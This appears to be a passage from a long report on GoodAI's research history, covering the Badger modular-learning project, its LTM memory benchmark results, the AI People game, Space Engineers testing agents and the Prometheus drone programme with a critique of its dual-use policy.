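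The first $24,000 went to Tomáš Mikolov's group at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics, and Cybernetics. The group wanted a simpler version of novelty search, a method that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another rather than approaching a goal. This helps in a maze where the direct route is a dead end. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), Herel, Zogatova and colleagues scattered "sugars" around a maze and rewarded only the first agent to reach each one, which gave agents a reason to explore new places. Their method solved a hard maze in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 23 for novelty search and none for agents rewarded for approaching the exit. On the hardest maze it led novelty search by 24 to 14, but the difference was not statistically significant.

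Ferran Alet's grant led to a system that learns which quantities stay constant in a physical process. In *Noether Networks*, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021) gave it data from an ideal pendulum with momentum p and angle q. It recovered the conserved quantity as p² − 2.99 cos(q), where the true coefficient is 3.00, and its prediction error fell from 0.0563 to 0.0423. The gains were modest on videos of real objects. Like Badger, the system has an inner and an outer loop, but its inner loop changes the network's weights, which Badger's does not.

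Deepak Pathak had proposed a learner built from copies of one module, much like Badger. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), a paper from that grant, instead trained one policy to explore and another to reach goals shown as images. These three papers are useful research on exploration and learning, but none tests whether a group of identical experts can become a general learner.

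By June 2021, Badger had become a family of projects. GoodAI (2021) named four aims in its roadmap for 2021/22: learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-ended learning in which agents invent their own goals, and applying learned methods to unfamiliar problems. Koopman Badger, a program for training other systems, worked significantly better on new tasks than earlier programs of its type. Attention Badger could handle inputs of different sizes, but using ten times as many experts required about 100 times as much communication. A version intended to replace the standard way of training networks did not yet have a minimal working agent.

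"Manual Badger" abandoned the outer loop. It started with a separate policy for each expert, partly written by hand, and GoodAI hoped the policies would become more alike over time. The company was now exploring alternatives to both main features of the original design, the shared policy and the training that finds it.

Manual Badger included work on memetics, the study of how ideas spread by imitation. In a paper from April 2021, Nicholas Guttenberg and Rosa simulated agents that could copy each other's messages, or "memes", according to their own preferences. In an October 2021 post, *Memetic Experiments for an Open-Ended Learning Paradigm*, GoodAI reported that new memes kept appearing while some old ones survived. GoodAI thought this variety was probably necessary for open-ended learning, but not sufficient. The memes neither helped nor harmed the agents' ability to learn their tasks.

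The theme continued at Cells to Societies, a 2022 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. That June, GoodAI published notes from the workshop on how culture accumulates. Soon afterwards, it turned towards LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions.

### What became of the bet

GoodAI's *Badger Architecture* describes the company's central bet that a modular system could scale further than a single large one. Language models count against that bet but support the other half of Badger's design, its inner and outer learning loops. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation while its weights stay fixed, which is what the inner loop was meant to do. The conversation serves as its memory, and its earlier training corresponds to the outer loop. This comparison is an inference from how the systems work, not a test result.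 Agents can also keep such lessons between tasks. *ManimAgent* (2026) describes a system that makes teaching animations and consults a store of past successes and failures before each new one, without changing its weights.

But this ability came from large networks trained on enormous amounts of text, not from small experts trained in minimal environments. Rosa and colleagues had defended Badger's cost by suggesting that waiting for similar flexibility to emerge in one large network might be even less feasible, but that approach worked, although it was expensive.

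Most language models are also somewhat like Badger's group of experts, because they apply the same weights at every position in a text and the positions exchange information through attention. Several agents running on one model are similar too, since they share a policy and keep separate memories.

Such agents can pass on useful knowledge, which Guttenberg and Rosa's memes did not do. In *Forage V2* (2026), a weaker model received documents that a stronger one had built up over several runs, so it could start from the stronger model's conclusions. Some of the knowledge may still get lost, as the title of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) suggests. That paper compares one agent that plays eight rounds in a single conversation with a chain of eight agents that leave notes for their successors.

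## Why did GoodAI turn to language-model agents, games and drones?

GoodAI turned to language models because a ready-made model could do an agent's reasoning, so the company could work on memory and learning. In *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*, Rosa (2023) called the language model a "reasoning engine" and long-term memory the foundation for continual learning. He thought video games were an ideal place to develop such agents, and he described GoodAI's own game as a commercial stepping stone towards general AI. GoodAI took up drones because it was looking for uses in which AI could do the most good.

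The change took about two years. Rosa dated it to 2021, when GoodAI began applying its research to characters in the game that became *AI People*. The timeline in GoodAI's *About* dates the work on language models to November 2022, but Badger was still a major research project that year. Rosa wrote in *Review of 2022 & Plans for 2023* (2023) that by April 2023 the game characters took up most of his time, followed by *Space Engineers* and then Badger.

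### Experiments in *Space Engineers*

GoodAI had already spent several years using its sister company's game for research. This work included iv4XR, a European project to build agents that test games and virtual-reality software. The project ran from October 2019 to December 2022, according to *iv4XR*, a page from INESC-ID, the Portuguese institute that coordinated the project. The EU contributed over €3.5 million, according to GoodAI's *AI and game testing for European extended reality project (iv4XR)* (2021).

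Before each major release of *Space Engineers*, testers spent about 96 hours working through 1,322 checks by hand. *Behavior Driven Development for 3D games* (Pastor Ricós, Marín and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had tried replaying a tester's recorded inputs, but this failed in nearly all tests. An iv4XR agent instead reads the positions and properties of objects directly from the game. In one test, the agent starts with no components and uses a grinder to take a block apart. The program then checks that the agent has collected 30 steel plates, five computers and the right numbers of four other parts.

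The team automated 236 of the checks and estimated that this saved 17 hours each time. One test caught a bug in the astronaut's magnetic boots. GoodAI's *AI in Games* (2022) had given a higher figure of 28 hours, with another 68 to come. These add up to the full 96 hours, so GoodAI apparently expected to automate every check. Pastor Ricós and colleagues were more cautious because the agents still had trouble judging graphics and sound.

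VeriDream, the EU robotics project, had €2 million for six organisations over two years from October 2020, according to GoodAI's *VeriDream*. GoodAI and a Sorbonne laboratory used the project to make many-legged robots walk in *Space Engineers*. They chose a "quality diversity" algorithm, which looks for a range of different good solutions instead of a single best one. This helps when players build robots with unusual legs. GoodAI reported in November 2022 that experiments were continuing.

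The third project was a spaceship generator, which GoodAI released in October 2022. Researchers at Araya and Barnard College developed it with a GoodAI grant. The program breeds new ships from an initial population, and the user picks and modifies the ones they like. The game can then load the resulting blueprint. Ships are harder to generate than scenery because they have to both fly and look good.

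None of these projects needed a language model, but they gave GoodAI practice in connecting agents to a complicated world. Two of the staff who worked on iv4XR, Joseph Davidson and Karel Hovorka, later worked on agents with memory.

### Giving a language model a memory

A language model can use the messages people send it only while they are in its context, the text it is currently processing. The context has a maximum length, so in a long enough conversation the earliest messages drop out.

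GoodAI kept the old messages in a separate store and fetched them when they were needed. Castillo, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, describe an early version, LTMAgent1, which works like this:

1. The program cuts the conversation into overlapping passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a new message arrives, the language model writes several search queries, and the program looks for passages with similar embeddings.
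3. The program adds those passages to the model's context in chronological order, with the time of each. They can take up half of the space.
4. The model also keeps a scratchpad of current facts, which it updates as they change.

The scratchpad is useful because search alone can return outdated facts. Suppose a user asks for two carrots and two steaks, and a week later mentions buying one of the carrots. A search for "shopping list" might find the first message and miss the second. With a scratchpad, the agent can reduce the number of carrots on the list to one as soon as the user mentions the purchase. A simpler agent without the scratchpad or the extra queries scored three points lower than LTMAgent1 and did worse on shopping lists, but did better on questions about what other people believe.

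In March 2024, GoodAI put its memory system into a free, open-source personal assistant called Charlie Mnemonic. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could send emails, run code and control a drone (Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic*). It stored the user's messages, its own replies and the results of its actions. A user could teach it to write differently to Anna than to John, and it would apply the lesson in later conversations.

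Alloin and colleagues called Charlie the first personal assistant with long-term memory. Whether it was first depends on what counts as an assistant, since GoodAI had tested MemGPT, a rival conversational agent with long-term memory, three weeks earlier. They also called privacy a cornerstone of the design, but Charlie never deleted anything. When a user told it to forget an instruction, it stopped following it but kept the original message. Its memory was stored on the user's computer, but prompts went to OpenAI.

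They wrote that further development would depend on making the project profitable. The latest release listed on GoodAI's page about Charlie is the fifth major update, from October 2024, which let users search their past conversations.

### The LTM Benchmark

GoodAI's researchers had been trying different memory designs but could not tell which was better, so they released the LTM Benchmark in February 2024. Castillo and colleagues linked it to the gradual learning contest of 2017. In April, Rosa announced a version with more standardised results in *GoodAI LTM Benchmark v3 Released* (2024). *Beyond Prompts*, a conference paper by Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024), gives the full account.

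The benchmark is one very long conversation in which several tests overlap. In the shopping test, a simulated user changes a list six times, and between changes tells jokes, gives directions around a fictional town or has the agent play a restaurant customer. At the end, the user asks what is on the list. The score depends on whether the agent gives the right number of items, gets the items and quantities right, and invents none.

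There are 11 kinds of test, and each agent does three of each. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues convert every result to a number from 0 to 1, average the three and add up the averages, so a perfect score is 11. They can also set how far apart the relevant messages are. The table gives some of their scores, with distances in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Agent | Maximum context | Spread over 32,000 tokens | Over 200,000 | Over 500,000 |
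|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with GoodAI's memory | 8,000 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Memory helped most when the conversation was too long for the model to read in full. At 32,000 tokens, Claude 3 Opus could still read everything relevant, and it did better without GoodAI's memory system, which gave it only selected passages.

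Castillo-Bolado and colleagues concluded that models with short contexts and added memory did as well as or better than models with longer contexts. This is true against GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus in the longer conversations, but not against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the whole conversation in its context. Gemini scored a little more than a point above the best memory agent, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

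Switching between tasks was a problem in itself. Llama 3 scored 8.2 out of 11 when it took the tests separately, but 1.9 out of 10 when the researchers mixed them together, even though the information for each test lay within about 2,000 tokens. This is probably the benchmark's most useful result, because people change the subject when they talk to an assistant.

GoodAI designed both the test and some of the agents that did well on it. When all three used the same language model in the longest conversation, GoodAI's memory system scored 4.7, MemoryBank 3.6 and MemGPT 2.0. GoodAI published the code and data, so others could check the results. The agents attempted each kind of test only three times, and the automatic grader made mistakes, such as confusing dishes an agent had discussed with dishes it had ordered. A larger trial would have been expensive, since the published runs cost about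 $7,200.

These scores are from 2024, and the models in the table are long out of date. But in 2026, much larger companies had still not solved the memory problem that GoodAI had picked. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) still thought that researchers had too few ways to test memory. In *When Memory Spans Months*, the technology company Genies tested agents on information that changes over months. The best systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 at a distance of three months, and only Claude Fable 5 earned any points on questions that required several steps of reasoning about changing facts.

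### Characters in *AI People*

*AI People* is a sandbox game in which language models control the characters. Rosa's 2023 account of the agents describes how they work, and an invented example can show the steps. Suppose a character called Eva wants to cook dinner:

1. GoodAI's designers have described Eva's personality in plain text. The game adds a description of what she can observe and what has just happened.
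2. The program searches her long-term memory for whatever is relevant, recent or important. It might find that a neighbour borrowed her pan.
3. The language model produces a plan, such as getting the pan back and then cooking. The program divides this into smaller tasks until each one is an action the game allows, like walking or picking something up.
4. The game carries out the actions. If the neighbour refuses to return the pan, the model learns that the plan has failed and makes another.

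Nobody writes Eva's behaviour in advance. Rosa acknowledged that this made the behaviour unreliable, because a slight change in the prompt could produce a very different response, and sometimes nonsense. Rosa (2024) later described an "AI Director" that was supposed to turn the characters' actions into a good story.

In August 2024, Keen Software House's *AI People* (2024) gave 19 September as the launch date for the alpha, an early public version of the game. GoodAI's *AI People Alpha Officially Released* confirms that it came out, with an 18+ rating and no goals for players. Players had to pay a monthly subscription and use GoodAI's own platform instead of a store such as Steam. The subscription covered the cost of running the models in the cloud, according to GoodAI's *AI People Alpha Release Date Announced*. A later update, announced in GoodAI's *AI People Now with Local LLM*, added a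 model that runs on the player's computer.

It is unclear how many people played the *AI People* alpha or what they thought of it, but selling it outside the main stores and charging a monthly fee probably kept the audience small. Rosa's blog still lists the game among his current projects, so he does not seem to have abandoned it.

### Language models and *Space Engineers*

The clearest example of a language-model agent in *Space Engineers* comes from Google DeepMind, not GoodAI. Keen Software House's *DeepMind's SIMA 2 Learns, Plays, and Explores in Space Engineers* (2025) describes how DeepMind used the game to train and test SIMA 2, an agent that follows spoken or written instructions in virtual worlds. Building is a separate problem, because placing blocks in the wrong order can make a structure impossible to finish. Marais's Utrecht University thesis, *Automated Testing of Agent-Driven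 Construction in 3D Environments* (2025), extended the iv4XR software with a planning algorithm that works out a suitable order.

Readers of Rosa's blog have asked when such agents will reach *Space Engineers 2*. In *Marek's Dev Diary*, Rosa (2026) described characters that warn their allies, retreat when injured and look for new cover when someone destroys theirs. He did not mention language models, and game developers have long programmed such behaviour without them.

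Rosa considered using language-model agents to write the games. He complained that existing coding tools could not observe a game while it was running, and said GoodAI was exploring its own coding agent (Rosa, 2025).

### From patrol drones to Prometheus

GoodAI's drone work began with security. In *Collective intelligence in practice*, Rosa (2023) argued that several cheap drones working together could replace a few expensive ones, if people could direct them without special training. From February 2023, GoodAI worked on a pilot project with Community Crime Prevention, a non-profit in Hout Bay, South Africa, that wanted drones to answer residents' alarms, patrol high-risk areas and search the surrounding wilderness. GoodAI developed control software called Groundstation for the project. In December 2024, GoodAI announced that South Africa's aviation authority had approved the software for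 remote operations.

GoodAI added language models to its drone work in 2023. Rosa (2023) showed an agent learning to fly a quadcopter after people explained the available commands and how to send them. GoodAI's current drone project, Prometheus, divides the work the same way. Rosa (2025), in *Prometheus*, told a reader that the drone sends the language model the goal and a text description of the camera view, and the model returns a command such as "take_off" or "move_to" with a position. A separate controller works the motors, so the model sets the destination but does not have to keep the drone in the air.

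Four engineers built two prototype drones and a charging dock in four months, and Rosa presented them in November 2025. The drones could map their surroundings, avoid obstacles, take off and land by themselves, and return to the dock to recharge. Their flight times were short, and they had trouble with glass and very narrow corridors.

GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026) reports a more realistic test on 7 April 2026. A drone flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and flew back out without GPS or a pilot. Someone gave it general directions with a few mouse clicks, and it found a safe path itself. On 16 June, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype, V2, that "flies, explores, and scans on its own".

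GoodAI advertises more than this. On its product page, GoodAI's *Prometheus*, the company writes that every drone has a language model on board and that the drones work in swarms without a radio link. Further down the same page, its development plan describes a model in the cloud that controls one real drone, and swarms that exist only in simulation. Separating the two gives this picture:

| Capability | Status in GoodAI's accounts |
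|---|---|
| Indoor flight, mapping, take-off and landing | Real prototypes do this |
| Flight through smoke and corridors | One real drone did it in a test, with directions from a person |
| Charging without help | A prototype works, and GoodAI is still making it reliable |
| A language model choosing the drone's actions | A cloud model controls a real drone |
| A language model on the drone itself | Planned |
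| Several drones cooperating | Works in simulation, planned for real buildings |
| Use by fire brigades | GoodAI is looking for partners, and its video of a rescue is AI-generated |

The difference matters most in a burning building, where a drone that relies on the cloud may lose its connection. GoodAI's claim that V2 needs no signal could still be true of its flying and mapping, which do not require a language model. The announcement of V2 leaves unclear where the language model runs.

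Rosa planned to move the project into a new business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and advertised for a founding chief executive. The business would sell complete drones at first and later license its software to other manufacturers. In June 2026, GoodAI was still looking for organisations to try the drones in their work, and it still invites investors on its product page to join an early funding round.

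### "Killer robots" and dual-use drones

In August 2017, GoodAI announced that it had joined 116 AI companies from 26 countries in signing an open letter to the United Nations. GoodAI said the letter urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Such a ban would not cover a drone that maps a building or carries medical supplies, so Prometheus, as GoodAI has shown it, is compatible with the company's 2017 position.

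GoodAI now describes Prometheus as "dual-use by design", meaning suited to both civilian and military purposes. It plans to start with search and rescue and industrial inspection, but is open to defence work that fits "European security and democratic values". It also promises to keep a human "in command", setting the goals and limits while the drones fly themselves. The civilian case is good, because a fire crew without a trained pilot could learn where people are trapped before anyone enters the smoke.

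However, the policy leaves out the most important limit, because it neither rules out weapons nor requires a person to approve each use of force. This omission is more serious because GoodAI aims to make drones that work without a signal. A commander can give such a drone orders before it leaves but may be unable to correct or stop it afterwards. An error that might only waste a flight in a search for survivors could kill someone if the drone is armed.

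GoodAI argues that it should go ahead because "this technology will exist" and the question is who builds it, and where. This kind of reasoning drives an AI race, the problem GoodAI asked contestants to solve in 2018. A company in any country can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others another reason to hurry.

The defence that GoodAI is too small to set the pace of development applies here too, and Europe understandably wants to avoid buying all its rescue drones from abroad. But these points only justify building a European drone, which a company can do while publicly refusing to arm it. GoodAI's signature in 2017 supported the idea that countries could agree not to use certain weapons, even if someone could build them.
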